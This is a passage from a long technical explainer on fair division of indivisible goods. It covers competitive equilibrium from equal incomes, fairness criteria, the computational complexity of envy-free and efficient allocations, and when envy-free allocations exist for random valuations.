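Suppose agent 1 gets e, agent 2 gets f, agent 3 gets a and b, and agent 4 gets c and d. Nobody is envious, and each object goes to the agent who values it most, so the allocation is efficient even against allocations that split objects. But agent 1 prefers a and c (12) to e (10), so a and c must cost more than 1. Agent 2 prefers b and d to f, so b and d must also cost more than 1. Then a, b, c and d cost more than 2 in total, but agents 3 and 4 have only 2 to spend.

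The table has eight other envy-free allocations, all wasteful, and no prices support any of them. In six, two agents could make a trade that benefits both. In the other two, a sum like the one above leads to the same contradiction. So this instance has an envy-free and efficient allocation but no CEEI, and removing the ties by slightly changing the numbers doesn't alter this. In 2014 Bouveret and Lemaître left open whether envy-freeness and efficiency together imply CEEI when there are no ties, and suspected that the answer was no.

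### A scale of fairness criteria

Bouveret and Lemaître place CEEI at the top of a scale of five criteria. Each one implies those above it in this table:

| Criterion | What it requires | Can efficiency be added? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin share | Each agent gets at least what it could secure by dividing the objects into n bundles and taking the worst | Yes |
| Proportional share | Each agent gets at least 1/n of its total value | Yes |
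| Min-max share | Each agent gets at least what it could secure if someone else divided the objects into n bundles and it chose first | Yes |
| Envy-freeness | No agent prefers another's bundle | Not always |
| CEEI | Equal-budget prices support the allocation | Already efficient if there are no ties |

Like proportionality, the first three criteria only set a minimum for each agent's own bundle, so they still hold after improving trades. Envy-freeness may fail after such trades.

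No two of the criteria are equivalent. Suppose, for example, that agent 1 values three objects at 2 each, while agents 2 and 3 both value them at 3, 2 and 1. Giving the first object to agent 3, the second to agent 2 and the third to agent 1 is proportional. But the min-max share of agents 2 and 3 is 3, and they can both reach it only by taking all three objects, which leaves agent 1 with nothing.

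An instance can also satisfy the min-max criterion without having an envy-free allocation. Let agents 1 and 2 both value four objects at 10, 6, 6 and 1, and let agent 3 value them at 1, 6, 6 and 10. Every agent's min-max share is 10. Giving the first object to agent 1, the middle two to agent 2 and the last to agent 3 gives each agent at least that much. In an envy-free allocation, agents 1 and 2 would need bundles of equal value, because their tastes are identical. This happens only if each gets one of the middle objects or both get nothing, and either way they envy agent 3.

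The most demanding criterion on the scale that an instance can satisfy also measures how much the agents' interests conflict. Ariel Procaccia and Junxing Wang proved in 2014 that some instances cannot satisfy even the maximin share criterion, though every random instance that Bouveret and Lemaître generated could.

### Slightly unequal budgets

CEEI often fails to exist only because the budgets are exactly equal. If two agents want the same object and have budgets of 1 and 1.01, only the richer agent can buy it at a price of 1.01. In the four-agent table above, giving agents 3 and 4 budgets of 1.02 is enough. At prices of 0.51 for a, b, c and d and 1 for e and f, each agent then buys its bundle from the envy-free and efficient allocation.

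Babaioff and colleagues prove that if two agents have additive values and their budgets are close enough but not equal, prices that clear the market always exist. They assume that agents are not indifferent between different bundles, except where objects are identical. The resulting allocation is efficient, because the proof of efficiency works for any budgets, but it may not be envy-free, and with a single object it cannot be. They left open whether nearly equal budgets are enough for three or more agents. They also report an example with four agents and very different budgets in which small adjustments do not help.

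*The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* (Budish, 2008; final version published in 2011) applies the idea to allocating university courses. Students may regard some courses as complements, so their values need not be additive. The method gives students random budgets between 1 and slightly more than 1 and looks for prices at which demand nearly matches the available seats.

Budish proves that if there are M courses and each student takes k of them, such prices exist with a mismatch of at most √(2kM)/2. The mismatch is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in each course. At Harvard Business School, with five courses per student and 50 courses, the bound is about 11. That could mean an error of 11 seats in one course or three seats in each of 13 courses, out of about 4,500 seats allocated each semester. The bound doesn't grow with the number of students.

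At these prices, the allocation is efficient for the seats it hands out, but it may leave a few seats empty and overfill some courses. If the budgets are close enough, any envy one student has of another's schedule disappears once one suitable course is removed from that schedule.

To see why, suppose that student i would still prefer student j's bundle of k courses no matter which one course was removed. Each of the k smaller bundles must then cost more than i's budget. Together they contain every course k − 1 times, so j's whole bundle costs more than k/(k − 1) times i's budget. With five courses, j's budget would have to be more than 25% larger than i's, so any smaller gap rules out this kind of envy.

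### Many copies and different tastes

More copies of the same objects also help, as long as the agents' tastes differ. Suppose that agent 1 values objects of type a at 3 and type b at 2, and agent 2 values them at 5 and 4. Both prefer a, but agent 1's preference is relatively stronger. With one, three or five copies of each type, no envy-free allocation exists. With any even number of copies of each, the agents can avoid envy by splitting both types equally.

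With seven copies of each type, an envy-free allocation becomes possible. Agent 1 takes six a's, and agent 2 takes the other a and all seven b's. Agent 1 values its own bundle at 18 and the other at 17, while agent 2 values its own at 33 and the other at 30. With six or more copies of each type, an envy-free allocation always exists, even if the numbers of copies differ. If agent 2 instead valued each a at 59 and each b at 40, much closer in proportion to agent 1's values, the first odd number of copies of each type to work would be 31.

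Gorantla, Marwaha and Velusamy proved in 2023 that for any number of agents with additive values, no two of whom have values that are multiples of each other's, there is a finite number μ such that an envy-free allocation exists if every type has at least μ copies. Their theorem also covers groups of agents with identical tastes, but the group sizes then matter. For example, two agents with identical tastes cannot share an odd number of copies of a single type without envy, however large that number is.

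A simple division shows how differences in taste make room for rounding. Scale each agent's values for the types so that their squares add up to 1. Of each type, give every agent a share of

1/n + (1/n) × (the agent's value − the average value among the agents).

The shares of each type are nonnegative and add up to 1. Multiplying out shows that agent i values its own bundle above agent k's by 1/(2n) times the squared distance between their lists of values, which is positive whenever the lists differ. With K copies of every type, this margin is multiplied by K. Rounding the shares to whole copies changes each agent's number of copies of any type by less than one, so the loss from rounding does not grow with K. For large enough K, the margin exceeds the loss, and the rounded allocation is envy-free.

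Gagushin, Mertzanidis and Psomas (2025), in *On the Existence of Fair Allocations for Goods and Chores*, use this kind of argument to give the first explicit bounds on μ for any number of agents and types. They start from a division with a guaranteed margin, use a linear program to find the division whose smallest margin is as large as possible, and round it. The rounded allocation is envy-free if no single object is worth too much compared with the distances between the agents' tastes.

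If δ measures how different the groups' values are, t is the number of types and g is the greatest common divisor of the group sizes, the number of copies needed is at most of the order of tn³/(gδ²). If no two agents have the same tastes, the bound is of the order of n³/δ² and does not depend on the number of types. For two groups, Gorantla and colleagues had shown that at least of the order of n²/(gδ) copies are needed, so the number must grow as the groups' tastes become more alike.

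These theorems guarantee envy-freeness but not efficiency. In the example where agent 1 has values of 3 and 2 and agent 2 has values of 5 and 4, the allocation of seven copies of each type is efficient. But if there are eight copies of each and the agents split them equally, both gain when agent 1 trades four b's for three a's. Two agents can keep trading until the allocation is efficient without creating envy. Three or more may not be able to, and the linear program maximizes the margin against envy without regard to waste.

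Gagushin and colleagues also show that a proportional allocation exists if each agent's values are far enough from the average of all the agents' values. Some proportional allocation is then also efficient, because an improvement that leaves no agent worse off keeps the allocation proportional.

A guarantee of envy-freeness alone can be worth very little. In *Envy-Free Allocation of Indivisible Goods under Leontief Preferences*, Inamdar, Jain and Pandey (2026) study agents who need objects in fixed proportions, such as four processors and eight memory blocks for each copy of a program. They prove that if every agent needs at least two types of object, there is always an envy-free allocation that hands out every object.

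For each agent, the proof picks two types that the agent needs. It then gives all copies of each type to a single agent, so that nobody receives both types in any agent's pair. None of these bundles lets any agent run even one copy of its program, so every agent values all of them at zero. If two people each need a left and a right glove and there is one pair, each gets one glove. This avoids envy, but neither person can use their glove. The only efficient allocations give both gloves to one person, whom the other then envies.

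## How hard it is to tell whether such an allocation exists

If an instance meets none of these conditions, one has to search for an envy-free and efficient allocation or show that none exists. There are nᵐ ways to allocate m objects to n agents. With three agents and 20 objects, that is about 3.5 billion, and each additional object triples the number. Complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, helps to judge whether a method could avoid most of this search. A method runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

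### Splitting numbers into equal halves

A yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is there an envy-free allocation?" belongs to NP because the allocation itself is the proof, and checking it takes n(n − 1) comparisons of bundles. The hardest questions in NP are called *NP-complete*. Any other question in NP can be translated into each of them in polynomial time, so a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

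Partition is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with the same sum. Each number in such a list can represent an object that two agents both value at that number. Because the agents' values are identical, one envies the other unless their bundles are worth the same. An envy-free allocation of all the objects therefore exists if and only if the numbers split evenly. Lipton, Markakis, Mossel and Saberi proved in 2004 that deciding whether agents with additive values have such an allocation is NP-complete.

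Suppose two agents both value six objects at 17, 13, 11, 8, 6 and 5, for a total of 60. Each must get 30 to avoid envy, which is possible by splitting the objects into 17 + 13 and 11 + 8 + 6 + 5. If one point moves from the second object to the fourth, the values become 17, 12, 11, 9, 6 and 5. The total is still 60, but the agent with the first object now needs exactly 13 more, and no combination of 12, 11, 9, 6 and 5 makes 13, so no envy-free allocation exists.

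When two agents have identical values, one can gain only what the other loses, so every complete allocation is efficient. An allocation that is both envy-free and efficient therefore exists exactly when a complete envy-free one does. *Efficiency and Envy-freeness in Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Bouveret and Lang, 2008) proves that deciding whether such an allocation exists is NP-complete for any fixed number of agents with identical additive values.

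### Why checking efficiency is hard

Checking an allocation for envy only requires comparing its bundles, but checking it for waste requires ruling out every other allocation as an improvement. The question "Is this allocation efficient?" belongs to coNP because a single better allocation proves that the answer is no. coNP is the counterpart of NP and contains the questions for which every "no" has a short proof.

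For agents with additive values, this question is coNP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any in the class. The proof, by de Keijzer (2008), in *Three new complexity results for resource allocation problems*, starts from another NP-complete problem, which asks whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that every clause holds. His example has two clauses, "p or q or not r" and "not p or not q or not r". From any such formula he builds an allocation that can be improved exactly when suitable settings exist. Its agents, with names added here, are:

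- A bank holds one token per variable and values each at 1.
- Each variable has a "true" agent and a "false" agent, each holding a slip for every clause that its setting satisfies. Each slip is worth 1 to its holder, and the variable's token is worth as much to the holder as all its slips together.
- Each clause has an agent who holds a stamp worth 1 to it and would value any slip for its clause at 1.
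- A collector holds a prize, which it values at the number of clauses, here 2. It values each stamp at 1. The bank values the prize at 4, one more than its three tokens together.

The bank would gladly give up its tokens for the prize. But the collector needs all the stamps in return, each clause agent needs a slip for its stamp, and the "true" and "false" agents need a token for their slips. Each variable has only one token, so it can pay only one of its two agents. Setting p to true and q to false satisfies both clauses, and the corresponding trade is:

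| Agent | Gives up | Receives | Own value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Tokens for p and q | Prize | 3 → 5 |
| Collector | Prize | Both stamps | 2 → 2 |
| First clause | Stamp | Slip from "p true" | 1 → 1 |
| Second clause | Stamp | Slip from "q false" | 1 → 1 |
| "p true" | Slip | Token for p | 1 → 1 |
| "q false" | Slip | Token for q | 1 → 1 |

If no setting of the variables satisfies every clause, the allocation is efficient. Slips and stamps are worth 1 to everyone who wants them, so trading them produces no gain unless a token or the prize also moves. The bank can give up a token only if it gets the prize, which requires the whole chain of trades.

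### There is an allocation such that, for all others

Asking for both properties means asking whether there is an envy-free allocation that no other allocation improves on. This question has the form "there is … such that for all …", and questions of that form make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, at the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*. NP, at the first level, contains the questions that need only "there is". *Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2026) names two possible sources of difficulty, finding an envy-free allocation and checking that nothing improves on it. If a question is complete for the second level, even a correct "yes" has in general no short proof that a computer can check quickly, unless widely held beliefs about these classes are wrong.

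Bouveret and Lang proved that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when each agent is either satisfied or not and states its wishes as a logical formula, such as "a, or both b and c". Their reduction starts from a list of statements that may contradict one another. It creates one agent for each statement and uses the allocation to encode which variables are true, so that an agent is satisfied if its statement is true. An efficient allocation therefore satisfies a *maximal consistent* set of statements, meaning that they can all be true together and no other statement on the list can be added without contradiction.

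The reduction also gives the first statement's agent a twin with the same wishes, and both need the same single object. Satisfying one makes the other envious, so an envy-free allocation satisfies neither. An envy-free and efficient allocation therefore exists if and only if some maximal consistent set leaves out the first statement. For the statements "p and q", "not p" and "not q", the second and third form such a set, so such an allocation exists. If "p and q" were the only statement, every efficient allocation would satisfy one twin and make the other envious.

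This result doesn't carry over to additive values, which cannot express wishes like "both b and c". Bouveret and Lang showed only that the additive problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as everything in NP) and belongs to Σ₂ᵖ. They conjectured that it is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, which De Keijzer proved in 2008. De Keijzer, Bouveret and colleagues published the proof in *On the Complexity of Efficiency and Envy-Freeness in Fair Division* (2009), together with the result on checking efficiency.

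That proof uses a formula with two groups of variables and extends the construction with the bank and the collector. Each setting of the first group corresponds to envy-free allocations, and no other allocation is both envy-free and efficient. A chain of trades improves one of these allocations exactly if some setting of the second group, combined with the allocation's setting of the first, makes the formula true. So an envy-free and efficient allocation exists if and only if the first group has a setting for which no setting of the second makes the formula true.

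Suppose x is in the first group and y in the second. If the formula is "x or y" and "x or not y", setting x to false makes it impossible to satisfy both clauses, so an envy-free and efficient allocation exists. If it is "x or y" and "not x or not y", then for either value of x, some value of y satisfies both clauses, and every envy-free allocation is wasteful. The trade that removes the waste leaves the collector's value unchanged, but the collector then envies the bank by half a point, because the bank holds the prize and another object that the collector values at ½.

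For two agents with additive values, an envy-free allocation exists exactly when an envy-free and efficient one does. Requiring efficiency therefore does not make the existence problem harder, and the problem stays in NP. It can rise to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy only with three or more agents.

### Preferences that make the question easier

Bouveret and Lang looked for restrictions that make the problem easier. In one, each agent needs any one object from its own list, as when patients each need one compatible kidney. An allocation is then envy-free and efficient exactly when it satisfies everyone. If an agent gets no object on its list, either another agent holds one of those objects without needing it, which is wasteful, or other agents need all of them, and the agent envies those agents. A polynomial-time matching algorithm can determine whether everyone can get an object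 they need. If each agent instead needs one particular bundle, such as all the parts of a device, deciding whether an envy-free and efficient allocation exists is NP-complete.

The problem is also NP-complete if values are additive and each agent values every object at 0 or 1. Checking efficiency is then easy, because an allocation is efficient if every object that somebody wants goes to an agent who wants it. But finding an efficient allocation that is also envy-free remains hard. The proof uses groups of three agents with identical tastes, who want three objects that nobody else wants and three that other groups may want too. To avoid envy within a group, its members must get equal numbers of the objects they want, so the group gets all three contested objects or none. An envy-free and efficient allocation then exists only if some of these sets of three cover every contested object exactly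 once, and deciding this is a known NP-complete problem. Bouveret and Lang conjectured that allowing values of 0, 1 and 2 would make the problem as hard as it is for arbitrary additive values.

If there are as many objects as agents and everyone wants something, each agent must get one of its favourites. Ties can give an agent several favourites, and a matching algorithm can again determine in polynomial time whether such an allocation exists.

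### Listing the fractionally efficient allocations

Fractional efficiency is stricter than plain efficiency but much easier to check. Taking logarithms turns the products of value ratios around loops of trades into sums, so the loop test becomes a search for a loop with a negative sum, which standard algorithms can do. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi show that this takes on the order of nm(n + m) steps. The multipliers from Negishi's test also give a short proof of efficiency that any agent can check.

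If there are few agents and few ties, these allocations can all be listed. For two agents, if no two objects have the same value ratio, each cutoff in that ratio gives one allocation, so there are only m + 1 to test for envy.

Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi add further agents one at a time. Suppose agent 1 holds objects b and c, which it values at 4 each, and agent 2 holds a and d, which it values at 7 and 8. A third agent values a, b, c and d at 2, 5, 3 and 8. The ratio of agent 1's value to agent 3's is 4/5 for b and 4/3 for c, so agent 3 can take nothing, b, or both objects from agent 1. The ratio of agent 2's value to agent 3's is 7/2 for a and 1 for d, so agent 3 can take nothing, d, or both objects from agent 2. These choices give nine candidate allocations, each of which must pass the loop test because cutoffs between pairs of agents do not rule out loops through all three.

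This procedure finds every fractionally efficient three-agent allocation if it starts from every two-agent allocation on the list. Each such three-agent allocation has multipliers. Giving each of agent 3's objects to whichever of the other two agents has the larger multiplier times value produces a fractionally efficient two-agent allocation, which is already on the list. With 20 objects, the procedure produces at most 1,771 candidates out of the 3.5 billion allocations.

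For n agents, the method takes on the order of m to the power n(n − 1)/2 + 2 steps, which is m⁵ for three agents, m⁸ for four and m⁴⁷ for ten. If up to D + 1 objects have the same ratio for some pair of agents, the bound grows by a factor of 3 to the power D·n(n − 1)/2, since each tied object can go to either agent or be split between them. The method stays polynomial if D grows no faster than the logarithm of m, but if D grows like a power of m, the problem is NP-hard. Identical values are the extreme case, because all the ratios are equal and the cutoffs exclude nothing.

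Without fractional efficiency, the problem is NP-hard even if there are no ties. The proof raises agent 1's value for each object in the Partition instance by a tiny amount, different for each object, and lowers agent 2's by the same amount. If the original numbers can be split evenly, the agents now slightly prefer opposite halves, so giving each agent the half it prefers is envy-free. If they can't, both agents still prefer the larger part of any split, so one envies the other. Requiring fractional efficiency makes the problem easier because it leaves far fewer allocations to examine. But if none of those is envy-free, an envy-free and efficient allocation may still exist, because an efficient allocation need not be fractionally efficient.

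### Asking for less than efficiency

If n employees share n + 1 identical laptops, handing out all of them creates envy, but giving each employee one and leaving the last unassigned avoids it. *Computing Efficient Envy-Free Partial Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (Bredereck, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025) therefore allows unassigned objects and replaces efficiency with a minimum, t. This minimum can apply to the number of objects handed out, the number each agent gets, the sum of the agents' values or the lowest value any agent has for its own bundle.

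Even with t = 1, all four versions are strongly NP-hard for agents with identical values, so the difficulty does not come from large numbers. If every value is 0 or 1, all four can be solved in polynomial time for t = 1. For larger t, only the version that sets a minimum for every agent's value can still be solved in polynomial time. This is because any envy-free allocation that gives each agent at least t objects it wants can be reduced to exactly t of them per agent. Nobody is then envious, since nobody holds more than t objects, and a matching algorithm can look for such an allocation directly. With three possible values, 0 and two positive ones, all four versions are NP-hard again, even for t = 1.

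*Fair Allocation of Divisible Goods under Non-Linear Valuations* (Aziz, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that deciding whether an envy-free and efficient allocation exists is also hard when goods can be divided but an agent values a good only if it gets a large enough share, as when a community group needs at least half of a hall to hold a dinner. The problem is NP-hard even with three goods. With three indivisible objects it is easy, because there are only n³ ways to assign them to n agents.

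### What this means for small cases

These results describe how the work grows in the worst case, so they have little bearing on a family with ten heirlooms. Ten objects can be divided among three agents in 59,049 ways. A computer can check each of these allocations for envy, then compare the envy-free ones with all the others to see whether any avoids waste. *High-Multiplicity Fair Allocation Using Parametric Integer Linear Programming* (2020) describes the problem as tractable if there are few objects, or few agents and few types of object, but not if only the number of agents is small.

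The difficulty also depends on the size of the numbers. Suppose two agents each spread 100 points over the objects in whole numbers. A computer can go through the objects one by one and record which pairs of values agent 1's bundle can have for the two agents. The list never exceeds 101 × 101 pairs, however many objects there are, and the final list shows whether an envy-free allocation exists. Partition is hard for two agents only when the numbers have many digits. On a laptop, Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi's program handled each of 391 real disputes, with up to four agents and ten objects, in under 1,000 seconds.

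## Giving each object to whoever values it most: the first result for random instances

The hardness proofs rely on elaborate instances, such as the one with the bank and the collector, that are unlikely to arise when people divide an estate. Even so, no rule can avoid envy in every instance. Finding out how common the instances without an envy-free allocation are requires a way to generate instances, usually by drawing the agents' values at random. Halpern, Psomas and Zhang (2026), in *Truthful Fair Division under Stochastic Valuations*, point out that worst-case impossibility results depend on carefully constructed instances, and that envy-freeness is often achievable when the values are random.

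Here the values are random but a fixed rule determines the allocation, so the same table of values always leads to the same allocation. A lottery starts from given values and decides at random who gets what. Some methods use chance for both the values and the allocation. In *Designing Truthful Mechanisms for Asymptotic Fair Division*, Garg, Narayan and Shen (2025) draw the values at random, compute each agent's share of each object, and then draw lots to hand out whole objects according to those shares. Their method avoids envy for most random values. It also guarantees that no agent can expect to gain by misreporting its values. This second guarantee holds for any values, because the expectation is taken only over the lots.

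### The symmetric random model

Bai and Gölz call the simplest version the *symmetric model*. There are n agents with additive values and m objects, and each of the n × m values is drawn independently from the same distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. The upper limit of 1 is only a choice of units. No single number has positive probability, so ties almost never occur. Independence means that knowing some of the values doesn't help predict the others.

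With a uniform distribution, for example, ten agents and 50 objects make 500 numbers, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

The result requires the values to vary. *Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences* (Dang, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a distribution that always produces the value 1. Envy-freeness then requires everyone to get the same number of objects, which is impossible unless m is a multiple of n.

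### Why the rule works on average

Dickerson, Goldman and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Rise and Fall of Fairness*, were the first to ask when envy-free allocations exist for any number of agents with random values. They prove that giving each object to the agent who values it most produces an envy-free allocation with high probability if m is at least some constant times n log n.

The rule's allocation is efficient for every instance, random or not. It passes the column check that allocation R passed in the first section, so no other allocation improves on it, even one that splits objects.

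Envy depends on how many objects each agent wins and how much it likes them. In the symmetric model, each agent is equally likely to value an object most, so each wins it with probability 1/n and wins m/n objects on average.

An agent also values the objects it wins more, on average, than those that others win. Kale, Kulkarni and Garg (2025), in *Fairly Dividing Non-identical Random Items*, give a short proof. An agent's value for an object it wins is the highest of n draws, which is on average greater than a single draw. Its average value over all objects is a weighted average of its average over the objects it wins, with weight 1/n, and its average over those it loses, with weight (n − 1)/n. Since the average for won objects is above the overall average, the average for lost ones must be below it. By symmetry, the average for lost objects is the same whichever other agent won them.

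So each agent compares about m/n objects that it likes more than average with about m/n objects that it likes less than average.

When values are uniform, the winner of an object values it at n/(n + 1) on average, the mean of the highest of n draws. If the winner values an object at M, each other agent's value for it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and M, so it averages M/2. An agent therefore values an object that another agent wins at n/(2(n + 1)) on average, half as much as one it wins. With ten agents, the averages are 0.909 and 0.455.

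### Fifty objects and five hundred

Since a lost object is worth about half as much as a won one, an agent typically envies another only if the other has more than twice as many objects. How often that happens depends on how far the numbers of objects spread around their average. With ten agents and uniform values, the spread is as follows:

| | 50 objects | 500 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Average number that an agent wins | 5 | 50 |
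| Standard deviation of that number | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| Example of numbers that lead to envy | 3 against 7 | 33 against 67 |
| Distance of these numbers from the average | 0.9 standard deviations | 2.5 standard deviations |
| Chance that one particular agent envies another | about 1 in 6 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Average number of envious pairs, out of 90 | 15 | under 0.1 |

The last two rows use a normal approximation for the difference between the two bundles' values. In these rows, "agent 1 envies agent 2" and "agent 2 envies agent 1" count as separate pairs.

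With 50 objects, the rule usually fails. In about three quarters of instances, some agent gets at most two objects, which are worth at most 2 to it. The other nine agents have at least 48 objects in total, so at least one of them has six or more. The first agent values six of those objects at about 2.7 on average.

With 500 objects, the chance of any envy is less than one in ten, because it is at most the average number of envious pairs. In a simulation by Bai and Gölz, ten agents drew values for 500 objects from the same single-peaked distribution, and the rule avoided envy 87% of the time.

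When the rule fails, an envy-free allocation may still exist. For ten agents, Dickerson and colleagues nearly always found one by computer search with 30 objects or fewer.

### From averages to a guarantee

To prove the theorem, Dickerson and colleagues have to show that chance variation in the values doesn't make any agent prefer another's bundle to its own. Take two agents i and j, and the midpoint between agent i's expected value for its own bundle and its expected value for j's. With ten agents, 500 objects and uniform values, the expected values are 45.5 and 22.7, so the midpoint is 34.1. Agent i can envy j only if it values its own bundle at or below the midpoint, or j's bundle at or above it.

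Each bundle's value to i is a sum of m independent terms between 0 and 1, because each object adds its value to i if the bundle's owner wins it and 0 otherwise. By Chernoff's inequality, a sum of this kind with mean E is below (1 − ε)E with probability at most exp(−ε²E/2) and above (1 + ε)E with probability at most exp(−ε²E/3). Here E is proportional to m/n, while ε depends only on the relative gap between the two averages. So the chance that i envies j is at most 2exp(−cm/n), where the constant c depends on the distribution.

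There are n(n − 1) such pairs, so the chance that anyone is envious is less than 2n²exp(−cm/n). This bound is small when cm/n is well above 2 ln n, which holds when m is a large enough multiple of n log n. Dickerson and colleagues choose the multiple so that each pair's chance of envy is at most 1/m³. Since there are fewer than m² pairs, the rule fails with probability at most 1/m. The number of agents can stay fixed while the number of objects grows.

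The argument's constants are far from sharp. For ten agents with uniform values, the condition holds only from about 34,000 objects, although the rule already does well with 500. This is because Chernoff's inequality is crude for sums of this size. At 500 objects, it shows only that the chance of an agent's own bundle falling to the midpoint is at most 24%. The theorem therefore shows how the number of objects has to grow with the number of agents, but it is little help in estimating how many a particular family would need.

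This rule cannot reliably avoid envy among n agents with substantially fewer than n log n objects. Manurangsi and Suksompong (2018), in *When Do Envy-Free Allocations Exist?*, compare it to collecting coupons. Each object goes to a random agent, just as each purchase yields a random coupon, and completing a set of n coupons takes about n log n purchases. With 100 agents and 300 objects, each agent has a 4.9% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of receiving nothing, so on average about five agents receive nothing and envy others. Other rules can avoid envy with fewer objects, but Bai and Gölz found that, of the rules proved envy-free in the symmetric model by 2022, only this one was also efficient.

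### When there are barely more objects than agents

Dickerson and colleagues also prove that if m exceeds n by only a vanishing fraction of n, as with n + √n objects, an envy-free allocation cannot be counted on to exist, so no rule can reliably produce one.

This is because agents share favourites, and an agent who doesn't get its favourite needs at least two other objects. So if the n agents have k different favourites, avoiding envy takes at least 2n − k objects, as it does when agents only rank the objects.

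In the symmetric model, each agent's favourite is equally likely to be any of the m objects. An object is nobody's favourite with probability (1 − 1/m)ⁿ, which is about 37% if m is close to n. So only about 63% of the objects are somebody's favourite, and avoiding envy requires at least 1.37n objects. With 100 agents and 105 objects, for example, there are about 65 different favourites, so the agents would need about 135 objects.

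The published proof uses only the average number of shared favourites. It shows that the probability that no envy-free allocation exists stays above a constant, which can be anything up to about 0.197. *On the Existence of Envy-Free Allocations Beyond Additive Valuations* (2023) therefore describes the result as non-existence "with constant probability". The same count gives a stronger result. Changing one agent's favourite changes k by at most one, so k rarely differs from its average by more than a few multiples of √n. So when m is below about 1.3n, with high probability no envy-free allocation exists.

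This leaves a wide gap between 1.3n and n log n. Manurangsi and Suksompong showed that whether an envy-free allocation is likely to exist in that range depends largely on whether m is a multiple of n.

### What the theorem assumes

The existence theorem applies to more than the symmetric model. Apart from additive values, it needs the following assumptions:

| Assumption | Its role in the proof |
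|---|---|
| No single value has positive probability | Each object has only one agent who values it most |
| For each object, all agents are equally likely to have the highest value | Agents win equally many objects on average |
| Won objects are worth at least μ* on average and lost ones at most μ, where μ* > μ > 0 are constants that do not depend on n | Each agent expects to value its own bundle more than any other |
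| Values lie between 0 and 1, and values for different objects are independent | Chernoff's inequality applies |

With fixed constants, the gap does not shrink as the number of agents grows. For uniform values, Dickerson and colleagues use 2/3 and 1/2, which work whenever there are at least two agents.

The theorem does not require the agents to be independent, so their values for the same object may be correlated. In one of the article's examples, each object has a base value, drawn between 0.4 and 0.6, and each agent's value for it varies randomly around that base. The agents then tend to agree on which objects are good, but no agent is more likely than another to value an object most, so the theorem still holds. Kale and colleagues extend it to objects that each have their own distribution, with almost the same proof.

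The theorem limits this correlation, however. If the agents agreed almost perfectly about every object, the gap in value between the objects an agent wins and those it loses would nearly disappear. The theorem also excludes correlation between one agent's values for different objects, as when an agent either likes all the paintings in an estate or dislikes them all. A few such tastes could decide most of the comparison, and having many objects would no longer average out the luck.

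The non-existence theorem requires independent agents, because its proof treats their favourites as independent draws. But in the example with base values, correlation would only strengthen the conclusion, because agents who agree about quality share favourites more often and so need even more objects.

Dang and colleagues show that the rule can still avoid envy when the reported values are inaccurate. They assume that each reported value is the true value plus a random error, with all errors drawn independently from one distribution. A high reported value still tends to mean a high true value, so agents still value the objects they win more on average than those they lose. The allocation is envy-free for the true values with high probability, again with about n log n objects. But it may not be efficient, because an object can go to an agent who does not value it most.

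### The objection that agents are not alike

The rule compares values between agents, although neither envy-freeness nor efficiency depends on such comparisons. Kale and colleagues give an example with two objects, each worth 1 to agent 1 and 10 to agent 2. The rule gives both objects to agent 2, so agent 1 is envious. Giving each agent one object would be envy-free and efficient.

This also makes the rule easy to exploit. Garg and colleagues note that it is not truthful, meaning that agents can gain by misreporting their values. An agent who multiplied all its values by ten would win nearly everything.

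If one agent tends to have higher values than another, the rule gives it most of the objects, and the other agent may be very envious. This weakness does not show in the symmetric model, because everyone's values come from the same distribution. Bai and Gölz therefore argue that the result has limited lessons for other settings.

Rescaling each agent's values to the same total does not solve the problem. Bai and Gölz consider one agent whose values are uniform between 0 and 1, and others whose values are uniform between 1/3 and 2/3. Everyone's average is 1/2, so with many objects the rescaling changes almost nothing. But the first agent values about a third of the objects at more than 2/3, and it wins all of these, however many other agents there are. If there are 20 others, each of them wins only about 3% of the objects and values the first agent's bundle about eight times as much as its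 own.

The rule's success in the symmetric model is not evidence that it avoids envy for agents like these. Bai and Gölz fix the rule by choosing a multiplier for each agent so that all agents again have the same chance of winning an object.

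## How many objects are needed

In the symmetric model, envy-free allocations are unlikely when the number of objects m is below about 1.3n and likely once m is on the order of n log n. Manurangsi and Suksompong showed that the point between these bounds at which envy-free allocations become likely depends on whether m is a multiple of n.

In this table, "likely" means that such an allocation exists with high probability, and "unlikely" means that with high probability none exists. The results hold for any distribution whose density on the interval from 0 to 1 stays between two positive constants, including the uniform distribution.

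| Number of objects | Envy-free | Envy-free and efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than n | Impossible | Impossible |
| Exactly n | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Exactly 2n | Likely | Unsettled |
| 3n, 4n, 5n and so on | Likely | Likely |
| Not close to a multiple of n, up to a small constant times n log n / log log n | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Not a multiple of n, from a large constant times n log n / log log n up to the order of n log n | Likely | Unsettled |
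| At least a large constant times n log n | Likely | Likely |

### When n divides m

If m = rn for a whole number r, every agent can get r objects. Manurangsi and Suksompong prove that an envy-free allocation is likely in this case when r is at least 2. Their argument is simplest for uniform values and a fixed r of at least 3.

An agent's near-favourites are the objects it values at 1 − 2 log n / n or more. With 1,000 agents the cutoff is 0.986, and if there are 3,000 objects, each agent has about 41 near-favourites. Suppose the objects are divided into r groups of n, and each agent is to receive one near-favourite from each group. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved in 1964 that a perfect matching of n agents to n objects exists with high probability if each agent accepts each object independently with a probability slightly above log n / n. Here the probability is 2 log n / n, so with high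 probability the matchings exist, and every agent gets r near-favourites worth at least r − 2r log n / n in total.

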